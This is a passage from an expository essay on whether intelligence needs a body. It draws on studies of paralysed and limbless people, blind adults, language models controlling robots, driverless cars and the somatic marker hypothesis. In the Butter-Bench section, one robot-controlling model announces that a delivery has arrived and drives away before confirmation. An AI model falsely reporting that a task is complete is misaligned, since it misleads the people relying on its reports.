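Drugs now keep many more children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy alive, and researchers have found frequent problems among them. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies and concludes that general intelligence is largely preserved in types 2 and 3, with some weaknesses in working memory and processing speed. Results for treated children with type 1 ranged from typical development to severe delay. In one group of 20, 11 scored below 85 on cognitive tests and three scored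 above 115.

Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, studied 32 treated toddlers with type 1, of whom 14 scored below the normal range for cognition. Children who used their hands more skilfully tended to have higher cognitive scores (a correlation of 0.65), but overall muscle function was not clearly linked to cognition. Biagi and colleagues relate this to embodied cognition, since handling objects may help a child learn about the world. But the test often requires toddlers to handle things such as blocks and pegs, so a child with weak hands could lose marks on a problem she understood.

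A shortage of SMN could also damage the brain directly. Cells throughout the body make the protein, and scans of some severely affected children have shown changes in the brain. Early treatment seems to help. In *Longitudinal developmental profile of newborns and toddlers treated for spinal muscular atrophy*, four of 11 children who started treatment after symptoms appeared had low-average or abnormal cognitive scores, compared with one of seven who started earlier. However, early treatment both supplies the protein sooner and lets children move more, so either could explain the difference.

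Gnazzo and colleagues add a third possibility, that children who spend long periods in hospital and seldom play with others have fewer chances to learn. Any of these factors could explain why the group does worse on average. But some of the children reason well, which shows that reasoning doesn't require normal movement.

### Understanding actions without arms

Some theories claim that people understand an action by simulating it in the parts of the brain that control their own movements. On this view, someone who sees a hand reach for a cup unconsciously simulates the same reach. A person born without arms should then have trouble understanding what other people's arms are doing.

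In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza compared five people born with absent or severely shortened arms with people who had typical arms. Across eight experiments, the five generally recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements as efficiently as the comparison group, although individuals varied.

People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its true position, but not when that position would be awkward for a real arm to reach. Researchers had taken this illusion as a sign that viewers simulate the movement with their own bodies. But the participants without typical arms had the same illusion, so they must have learned what arms can do in some other way, probably by watching them. The experiments show that understanding an action doesn't require the limb that would perform it. They don't rule out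 every contribution from bodily experience, because many people born without arms learn to grasp things with their feet.

### Losing almost all movement

In locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, a person is awake but can move almost nothing except the eyes. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking one eye while an assistant recited the alphabet. Caroline Schnakers and colleagues gave locked-in patients cognitive tests that they could answer with eye movements (*Cognitive function in the locked-in syndrome*, 2008). The researchers found that patients with damage only in the brainstem could recover essentially intact cognition, and thought that additional brain damage explained most of the problems in other patients.

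People who lose even their eye movements might also become less able to think. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* defends the theory that ideas form when people act and notice the effects. It predicts that thinking will suffer in the last stage of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), because patients can no longer cause anything to happen.

This is hard to test because someone who cannot move at all can't answer questions. Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) enabled a man with ALS to communicate after he could no longer reliably control even his eyes. They implanted electrodes in his brain and taught him to change the activity of neurons near them, which raised or lowered the pitch of a tone. He used high and low tones to mean yes and no, and chose letters at about one a minute. He asked for particular food and music and gave instructions about his care.

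He could clearly still form wishes and plan sentences. But the implant also let him act and see the results again, so his case doesn't show what would happen to someone who spent years without that ability. ALS can also damage the frontal lobes, so if a patient's thinking did decline, the lack of movement might not be the cause.

### What do people born blind know about appearance?

Blind people can learn a great deal about what things look like, although as far as anyone knows they cannot experience seeing red. Philosophers such as John Locke thought that someone born blind could not acquire the idea of colour. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny gave blind and sighted adults the names of animals and asked them to order the animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely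 agreed except about colour.

This was surprising, because colour was the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words. If blind people had memorised descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people had instead inferred animals' appearance from what they knew about kinds of animals and their habitats. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can work out that it probably has fur and not feathers.

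In a later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim and other colleagues asked blind and sighted adults why things have the colours they do. Both groups expected two fruits of the same kind to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. A blind person may not know a particular fruit's colour but still know that it depends on biology, while a car's colour depends on what its maker and buyer wanted.

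These results are consistent with Harnad's view of grounding. Blind people can ground other words in what they touch, hear and smell, and use those words to learn about colour, much as his machine learned about zebras. The results also show that a concept can be useful without direct experience of what it describes.

Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language when her teacher spelled words into her hand, and later earned a university degree. Her case shows how much a person can learn mainly through touch. Nobody has tested a person born without any senses, and it is hard to see how such a person could learn a language or communicate.

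### Evidence that movement helps

The most famous experiment on the other side comes from Richard Held and Alan Hein's *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They put pairs of kittens in a round, striped chamber. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements moved a basket that carried the other. Both saw nearly the same things, but only the walking kitten could control what it saw. Most of the kittens had lived in darkness until the experiment began, and the pairs spent three hours a day in the chamber.

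The kittens that had walked learned to stretch out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop, but those that had ridden in the basket did not. After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, most of these passive kittens behaved normally, which suggests that they had suffered little lasting loss. The experiment supports the view that animals learn to guide their movements by sight partly through moving. It didn't test whether the passive kittens could solve problems that required no movement.

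Human babies also seem to learn about space by moving. In one task that Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière describe, a baby finds a toy several times in one place, then watches an adult hide it in another. Young babies usually keep searching the first place. At eight and a half months, babies who could crawl were better at finding the toy than babies who had never moved around by themselves. Babies who had moved around in a walker were also better, which suggests that the experience of moving matters, not just how mature a baby's muscles and brain are. But parents had chosen whether to use a walker, so the babies' homes may have differed in other ways.

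In a Dutch study, children who walked earlier used more spatial words at 32 months, partly because they explored more. How much the children explored also predicted their spatial memory at four and six, but the age at which they started walking did not. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière infer that moving around is linked to spatial skill in typical children but isn't necessary for it, because toddlers with SMA acquire the same skills without moving around. They also warn that a brain that develops without movement may use different methods, so these toddlers' success doesn't show that movement is unimportant for everyone else.

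### The failed test of action sentences

Theories that link language to the body also predicted that people would respond faster to a sentence about an action when making a matching movement. For many years this prediction seemed to have strong support. In *Grounding Language in Action* (2002), Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to show whether a sentence made sense by pressing a button, which required moving a hand towards or away from themselves. People were quicker to judge "Open the drawer" when moving towards themselves, and "Close the drawer" when moving away. This became known as the action-sentence compatibility effect, and many researchers took it as evidence that people understand such sentences by mentally acting them out.

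Morey, Kaschak, Glenberg and many other researchers later publicly committed to a method and analysis, then repeated one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect* (2022) reports that no laboratory found a reliable effect and that the combined estimate was essentially zero. The result is especially convincing because the two researchers who first reported the effect helped plan the test.

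Embodied theories of language have lost one of their best-known pieces of evidence, but they don't depend on this experiment alone. Brain scans have shown that reading words such as "kick" can activate areas that help to control the legs. Barsalou's critics could reply that this activity accompanies the meaning without being part of it, and they could have said the same about the compatibility effect. A stronger test is whether people who cannot make a movement still understand the word for it, as the people born without typical arms understood actions they had never performed.

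### Keeping a brain going without its own circulation

Researchers have also tried to separate a brain from the rest of the body. In 2019, Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and colleagues at Yale University took pig brains from a slaughterhouse and, four hours after death, began pumping an artificial fluid through their blood vessels. Over the next six hours, many cells resumed their normal chemistry, and some neurons in slices of the tissue could still send signals. But the brains showed none of the coordinated electrical activity that accompanies consciousness, and nothing suggests that they were thinking. The fluid also contained drugs that suppressed neural firing.

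A team at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center went further with living, anaesthetised pigs in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control* (2023). The surgeons separated the head's blood supply from the body's and used a computer-controlled pump to do the heart's work, copying the pressure and pulse of each pig's own circulation. The brain's electrical activity stayed the same or changed only slightly for several hours.

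The pump experiment shows that a brain can keep up its normal electrical activity for hours without the animal's own heart driving its blood supply, but not that a brain can think in a vat. The brain was still in the pig's head, the anaesthetic prevented any test of thinking, and the pump supplied blood that a living body had produced. The brain had also developed in a body, like the adult brain in a vat that Chen and colleagues imagine.

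### What the patients still have

None of these people had lost their whole body. Smith's heart kept beating under curare, and children with SMA can feel someone touch them. Many of the children have also experienced some movement. In Zappa's group, the first signs of illness appeared at about four months on average, so most of the children had probably moved more freely before then. Later, 15 of the 22 used powered wheelchairs.

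They also had people who looked after them and talked to them, which may matter more than being able to walk. In Romania, Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned young children in orphanages to stay there or move to foster families. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (2007) reports that, at four and a half, the children assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay and 109 for children who had always lived with their own families. The orphans could generally move and explore, but each carer looked after many children.

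A paralysed child also inherits a brain that evolved in animals that moved. SMA mainly destroys nerve cells in the spinal cord, which can leave the brain's systems for planning movement in place. Some of the brain's representation of the body may not depend on experience. Peter Brugger and colleagues (2000) studied a woman born without forearms or legs who felt vivid phantom hands and feet. If some of this representation is inherited, a person could reason well without ever moving and still rely on brain structures that evolved in ancestors with moving bodies. These cases are good evidence that an individual can think without normal movement, limbs or sight, but they do not show whether a mind could arise with no body anywhere in its history.

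## What can machines do that were trained without a body?

The patients in the previous section all had living bodies, and their brains had evolved in animals that moved. Language models have no living body and no such evolutionary history. They run on physical computers, but they learn mostly from text and images, without moving or touching anything. Their successes show what a system can do without a body of its own, and a body may help with the tasks they fail at.

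### Results in mathematics and physics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Whatever the method's origin, the agents used it to prove a result about fluids without having bodies or ever having felt a fluid.

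The result was one of many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

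*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The answers were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, and exposed several errors in the human solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The calculations were well defined, so they did not test whether the model could choose a problem worth working on.

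These results rule out the claim that a system must have its own body to reason about abstract subjects at the highest level. They also rule out the more modest claim that only a system that has pushed, fallen and felt resistance can reason well about space, force and motion. Lakoff and Johnson may be right that people build such concepts from bodily experience, but a machine can evidently acquire concepts that work well enough in some other way. Dreyfus's argument about relevance also looks weaker, because countless facts might matter to a hard proof and the agents picked out the useful ones without sharing our needs or our kind of body. These conclusions do not extend to physical skill.

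### Ratings of smells and movements

Researchers have tested whether lacking a body affects how language models describe the meanings of words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 English words on 18 scales with ratings from more than 4,000 people. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant something is or how easily people can picture it. Six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered actions with different parts of the body. When asked about the senses and actions, the OpenAI models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much human beings experience each thing.

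People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between people as their standard. A model met the standard on a scale if there was no clear sign that it agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. Four models were tested on seven general scales, and they met the standard in 16 of those 28 cases. They met it in only 4 of 24 cases for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. All six sensory and action successes were GPT-4's.

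Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while the older GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. The newer models tended to improve more on scales that were more closely related to sight. This relationship explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because a photograph of an object, such as a cactus, can give a fair idea of how it would feel.

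But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its use of images, and Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. The four main models all date from 2023. The scales also measure knowledge of human experience, which is only part of knowledge about the world. A model could misjudge how much people use their torsos when interacting with flowers and still give excellent advice about growing flowers.

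### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This seems paradoxical because people find checkers harder than picking up a cup.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so our brains do a lot of work whenever we pick up a cup, and we don't notice it. Abstract reasoning is a recent addition that we do slowly and rather badly, which is why it feels difficult and why computers can overtake us relatively easily. Early programmers also had to write down rules for whatever the machine did. This was harder for movement than for chess, because chess players can explain their moves but hardly anyone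 can explain how they tighten their grip when a wet glass starts to slip.

Modern systems learn from examples instead of hand-written rules, and people have recorded far more of their words than of their movements. A person would need about 20,000 years to read as much text as GPT-3 learned from, according to an estimate that Xu and colleagues cite. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large robotics contest whose training data contains about 1,950 hours of demonstrations, or less than twelve weeks. Mistakes in the physical world can also do permanent damage, such as breaking an egg, whereas a system can simply discard failed proofs.

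If a shortage of examples is the main obstacle, a model that has learned a lot from text and images might be able to use some of that knowledge to control a robot. Researchers have been testing this idea since the early 2020s. In many early systems, a language model planned the actions and other software controlled the movements, but newer tests often let the model control the robot directly.

### Language models in control of robots

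In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot and asked them to deliver butter. The tasks included finding a delivery, using a label about refrigeration to work out which bag probably held the butter, and waiting for the recipient to confirm that he had taken it. The robot had no arms, and the models moved it with simple commands such as "drive" and "rotate". Three people did the same tasks through a web page, without knowing the layout of the building.

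The models had trouble with maps and people. In one task, the recipient had left the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice and ask where he was. Every person did this, but none of the models did. One model announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later. A model also tried to take the robot down some stairs because it had not worked out that the robot had wheels. Once the researchers told it about the wheels, it reasoned that the robot should avoid stairs and began to do so.

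Robot arms need more precise control. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two-armed robots on 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, such as hanging up mugs and inserting a charger. To set the human standard, operators with more than 1,000 hours' experience controlled the robots remotely. In July 2026, the best systems trained on robot demonstrations performed far worse than these operators.

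In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the simulated tasks. The model used camera images to choose where each gripper should go next, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. Without extra training for these tasks, it outranked all 40 publicly listed robot systems. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, had succeeded less than 1% of the time with the same controls. Astra's original training may have included some robot data, so it is not a perfect example of a system that learned without a body.

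The October results were even higher. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which the model could study human demonstrations and then take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

| Test | Best machine's success rate | People's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Butter-Bench, October 2025 | 40% | 95% |
| RoboDojo, real robots, July 2026 | 12.8% | 100% |
| RoboDojo, simulation, July 2026 | 8.8% | 76% |
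| RoboDojo, simulation, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 22.5% | 76% |
| RoboDojo, simulation, GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations and up to ten times the steps, October 2026 | 81.9% | 76%, with the usual number of steps |

The human operators had to finish within the usual time limit, while the model averaged more than three hours per attempt, so the last row does not show that the model had become better than people.

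GPT-6 Astra and the robot-trained systems were good at different things. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model aligned blocks correctly half the time, which no robot-trained system ever managed. In a task with game tiles, the model could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's move but never completed the task, while the best robot-trained system completed it 90% of the time. Across the tasks that required precision, the model succeeded in only 4% of attempts. Bodily training seems to have helped the systems carry out movements more than choose them, much as Moravec would have expected.

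Some of the failures had little to do with bodily knowledge. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that a better way of connecting the same model to the robot raised its success at sorting objects by verbal instruction from 30% to 92%. The change helped less with picking objects off a moving conveyor belt, where success rose from 4% to 34%. Timing may be a deeper weakness. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), leading models planned movements of similar size regardless of how long the movements were supposed to take.

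### From simulation to real objects

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six tasks with real robot arms, allowing 40 actions per attempt. The best models scored between 45% and 48%, including credit for partial progress, but they seldom finished a task. Expert operators had completed RoboDojo's own versions of these tasks every time, though with different robots. One of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, also graded the attempts from video, which is a weakness of the study. Scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October.

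A bowl-stacking task shows what had improved. The bowls were too wide for the grippers, so a robot had to pinch the thin rim. The gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether it held a rim or nothing. The better models lifted the bowl slightly to check, while the weaker ones misread the sensor and often let go of a bowl they were holding. Five models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, and the other four managed 25% at most. None of the models could stand up two bottles that lay near the limit of the arms' reach.

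In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the model controlled eight real robots without demonstrations. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up a rigid object and put it down somewhere else, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. The same model made only one mistake in 50 physics calculations.

Household work combines many such actions. In the contest that Larchenko and colleagues entered, simulated robots had to complete 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People had demonstrated each task 200 times by remote control. The team came ninth, fully completing the task in 27.3% of its attempts. On 14 tasks, GPT-6 Astra met an average of 64% of the goals, compared with 11% for the team's robot-trained system. However, the team had chosen those tasks because Astra did better on them.

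Models did worse in other tests. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that three leading models completed none of 25 realistic simulated tasks, and that success was lower for robots with more joints to control. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 attempts to handle objects. It never succeeded in making a robot sit down, though five times it got within 20 centimetres of the target and gave the command to sit. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, found no evidence that any robot could work unattended for long periods across a broad range of tasks.

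### Cars without drivers

Driving is a narrower job, and machines already do it well. Waymo's cars show that a machine can be competent in a crowded physical world without being alive, although they cannot show what a bodiless system could do, because they have wheels, cameras and other sensors. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Part of this advantage may come from not having a human body, since a computer does not get tired or drunk.

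In November 2026, however, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

Most human drivers would understand at once why a police car was blocking the road. The Waymo car's mistake resembles the failures of relevance that Dreyfus described, in which a system handles ordinary cases well but misjudges an unusual one. Human drivers also make mistakes, and Waymo's figures suggest that these injure others more often than its cars' mistakes do. A car can therefore have a good safety record without understanding every situation as a human would. Such a record does not amount to general intelligence, since the car may be unable to do anything except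 drive.

### Do language models borrow other people's bodies?

Language models learn from text written by people with bodies. People who wrote that stoves are hot had burned their hands, and people who wrote about fluids had watched rivers and stirred coffee. A critic can therefore argue that a language model has not managed without a body, because it relies on the bodily experience of millions of people. Xu and colleagues mention a more sympathetic version of this idea, in which language serves as a substitute body.

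People also learn most of what they know from what others say or write, which philosophers call "testimony". No historian of ancient Rome has met an ancient Roman, and few people have measured the distance to the Sun. Blind people know a good deal about colour, partly because others have told them about it. If second-hand knowledge is real knowledge in these cases, being second-hand can't by itself make a machine's knowledge fake.

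The reply overlooks the experience that a historian brings to testimony. A historian who reads about the murder of Caesar has handled a knife and knows what a cut feels like, which helps her understand the account. A model that has learned only from text has no such experience. This is Harnad's dictionary problem again. The mathematical results show that a system can achieve a lot without solving this problem as people do, but the problem may matter least in mathematics.

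Both sides can agree that human bodies played a part in the history of today's models. They disagree about what happens when models face tasks that this history didn't prepare them for. Some of the robot results favour the critic. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, human demonstrations raised the model's success rate on four humanoid robot tasks from 71% to 91%, but they helped less as tasks became less like those demonstrated.

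One case from the same tests is harder to explain as copying. The model had to put a flower in a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the flower had no view of the opening. The model moved its other arm so that the camera on that arm had a view of the opening, and then inserted the flower. Human operators rarely do this because they can usually look at the vase directly. The model may still have learned from text that a second viewpoint helps, so this one case doesn't settle whether it was copying.

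A better experiment would use physical laws that no human body has encountered. Researchers could build a simulated world in which, for example, objects get heavier as they warm up and friction pushes them sideways. People and a language model would control the same simulated arm through the same screen, with the same number of moves and no explanation of the laws. Both would also do equivalent tasks in a world with ordinary physics.

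Suppose people succeed in 80% of the ordinary tasks and 60% of the strange ones, while the model succeeds in 70% of the ordinary tasks. If the model depends on borrowed experience of our world, its score on the strange tasks should fall much further than people's, perhaps to 10%. If reading has given it general ways of learning from what happens, its score should fall about as much as theirs, to around 50%. Researchers would need the ordinary tasks for comparison, to make sure that the model's difficulties did not come from poor timing or bad camera angles.

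A score of 50% would show that the model could learn beyond what people had told it. It would not show whether general intelligence could have arisen without any bodies. To test that, engineers would have to train a system without human text, images or demonstrations. Programs have taught themselves Go without these, but nobody has produced a general intelligence that way.

### Simulated bodies and imagined ones

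A model that controls a simulated arm may no longer count as bodiless. Fellous and colleagues would say that it has a body, but Ma and Narayanan would disagree. It is more useful to ask what the simulation provides. A simulated arm has a limited reach, a block falls if the arm lets go of it, and after a bad move the model has to deal with the results. The model can learn about cause and effect from this, as it could with a real arm.

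But a simulator contains only what its designers put in it. Leet and colleagues used real arms that sagged and cameras that gave misleading views of where things were. An agent in a simulator can also make hundreds of clumsy attempts without breaking anything, while Zhang and colleagues had to stop their tests on real arms because GPT-6 Astra's commands were damaging the equipment. Simulators are therefore good for learning which actions have which effects, but less reliable for learning delicate physical skills.

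A learned world model is less like a body. It is a neural network that predicts, often as images, what will happen if the agent takes a certain action, so that the agent can try out a move before making it. Several robot systems now use one. But the world model is part of the agent, and imagining a move does not correct the model's mistakes. If it wrongly predicts that a mug will stay on its hook, the mug stays there in every imagined attempt, and the agent can discover the error only by trying the move outside the model. The network also learns from recordings of real scenes and movements. It resembles a person's ability to imagine swinging a racket, which is useful but usually comes from having seen or swung one.

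Systems without bodies can also pass on what they learn in simulation to systems built for bodies. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, a language model wrote programs to control simulated robots, using information that a real robot would not have. The successful movements then became training examples for a smaller system that relied on camera images and the robot's sense of its own position.

If simulated arms count as bodies, the claim that intelligence needs a body is easier to defend, but it then means little more than that intelligence needs feedback. A system that works on mathematics already gets feedback from proof-checking software, which rejects any step that does not follow.

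## Does good judgement need emotions and bodily needs?

Feedback helps a system only if the system can tell good results from bad ones. Software can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, but people have no comparable test for whether they have chosen the right job or business partner. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues that people make such choices well only with help from their emotions. He traces emotion to homeostasis, the process that keeps an organism's temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within the range it needs to survive.

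### A man who passed the tests

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Damasio described a patient known as EVR. He had been a happily married father of two and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*. An operation at 35 to remove a brain tumour left him with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). This area lies above the eye sockets.

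EVR still got superior scores on intelligence tests. His attention, working memory and knowledge of social rules were normal, as Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) report in *The somatic marker hypothesis*. But he could no longer plan ahead, and he picked unsuitable friends and business partners. He went bankrupt and divorced twice. Deciding where to eat could take him hours. He compared menus and seating plans, drove to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still could not choose.

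An intelligence test supplies the problem and makes clear what counts as solving it. To choose a restaurant, EVR had to decide for himself how much each difference mattered and when to stop comparing. Although he was good at finding differences, he was bad at weighing them. If problem solving means what intelligence tests measure, his case shows that good judgement needs something more. Legg and Hutter's broader definition would count choosing a business partner as a problem, so on their view EVR had become worse at solving many problems and the tests had not detected the change.

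On either view, EVR had lost something that matters to general intelligence. It may not have been emotion, because the damaged area has several functions. Damasio suspected emotion because EVR and similar patients had trouble expressing emotions and experiencing feelings.

### How a bodily reaction could guide a choice

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose a woman loses her savings in a business that a charming friend runs. When she hears the news, her heart races and her stomach tightens. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex links this reaction to the kind of deal that caused it. Years later, another charming friend offers her a partnership. As she considers it, the same brain area sets off a version of the old reaction. This revived reaction is the somatic marker. She feels uneasy, perhaps without knowing why, and turns the offer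 down. A pleasant reaction would have drawn her towards the offer.

A somatic marker can influence a person's decision by two routes. In the "body loop", the heart and stomach react and nerves signal the change to the brain. In the "as-if loop", the brain only simulates the reaction, which is faster. Either way, the person can reject some options at once and save careful reasoning for the rest. In Newell and Simon's terms, the marker is a heuristic that reduces search. In Simon's own theory, emotion had a different function, which was to interrupt one goal in favour of a more urgent one.

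Someone without markers would have to reason through every option. Damasio's hypothesis predicts that such a person will either deliberate endlessly or choose things that others would dismiss immediately, and EVR did both.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others at the University of Iowa designed a card game to test the hypothesis. Players borrow $2,000 in play money and choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ or when the game will end.

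| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The expected gain from ten cards is the total of the wins minus the total of the losses. For deck B, which is a bad deck, and deck D, which is a good one, this gives

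$$\text{B: } 10 \times 100 - 1250 = -250 \qquad \text{D: } 10 \times 50 - 250 = +250$$

On average, a player therefore loses $25 per card from the decks that look more generous and gains $25 per card from the others.

The first study, in 1994, compared 44 healthy people with six patients whose brain damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients kept preferring the bad ones. EVR played several times and never learned. The Iowa team then measured the electrical conductance of players' skin, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. Both groups reacted after they won or lost, but only the healthy players began to react before they chose a card, especially from a bad deck.

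In 1997 the team paused the game at intervals to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) reports that healthy players began to sweat ahead of risky choices, and to prefer the good decks, before they could say which decks were good. They had a hunch by about the 50th card, and most had a clear understanding by about the 80th. About 30% never reached that understanding but still played normally. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

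### Players know more than they volunteer

The 1997 study used broad questions, such as how the player felt about the game. People may not mention an idea they are unsure of, so Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would keep if they could have only one. Another 20 students answered the original questions and played about equally well, so the detailed questions had not helped the first group play better.

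Most students could identify one of the best decks when the researchers first asked, after 20 cards. They also reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland (2005) added, in a later exchange with the Iowa team, that at least 80% knew by the 50th card that the $50 decks were the good ones. The sweating could therefore result from knowing that a deck is risky. Maia and McClelland accept that these results don't prove that conscious knowledge guided the choices. But the results do remove the main reason for thinking that something unconscious must have guided them.

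Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis is about emotion, which may be conscious or unconscious. They asked why, if knowledge is enough to cause both sweating and avoidance, the patients who knew which decks were bad showed neither. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the injury might cut the connections from knowledge to both behaviour and sweating. This is possible, but it implies that knowing the better option doesn't guarantee choosing it. Something has to connect knowing with choosing, and the dispute is about whether it is an emotion.

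The sweating is also hard to interpret as a sign of whether a deck is good or bad. In the original game, the bad decks have both worse average pay-offs and larger swings. Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the pay-offs so that the good decks had the larger swings. Players still preferred the good decks, but now sweated more before choosing from them than from the bad ones. Damasio and colleagues answered that a marker can be positive as well as negative. If so, players cannot rely on sweating alone to decide whether to take a card, and need some other signal.

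### A bad deck that starts well

Deck B's first loss comes only after nine wins in a row, according to Maia and McClelland. By then the deck has paid $900, twice what nine cards from deck D could have paid. A player has to learn that deck B is good and then unlearn it. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often find it difficult even in very simple tasks.

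Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by changing the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. With nothing else changed, the patients played about as well as healthy people. This is a serious problem for the somatic marker hypothesis, because people without markers should have trouble with either order. In a related study, patients who were worse at reversal learning also had more trouble in daily life, so the same weakness might explain some of EVR's decisions.

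Bechara and colleagues responded that reversal learning itself needs an emotional "stop" signal. If so, a narrower version of the hypothesis would survive, in which markers help people abandon a choice that has gone bad. Maia and McClelland doubt even this, because the ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, so a signal would not need to travel through the body. But reversal learning may not fully explain performance in the game either. Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, describe a study of people with schizophrenia who played the standard game normally. When the experimenters later changed which decks were good, the patients with the most severe loss of motivation and expression performed near chance, so they had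 apparently learned the original game despite being poor at reversals.

### Playing without feedback from the body

If decisions depend on signals from the body, people who receive fewer of them should choose badly. Dunn and colleagues review several tests of this prediction. People with spinal cord injuries in the neck, which block most sensation from the body, performed as well as healthy people. Six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that prevents the nervous system from properly controlling heart rate and sweating, performed better than the comparison group. Twenty people with damaged peripheral nerves performed slightly worse than healthy people, but as of 2006 this result had appeared only in conference abstracts.

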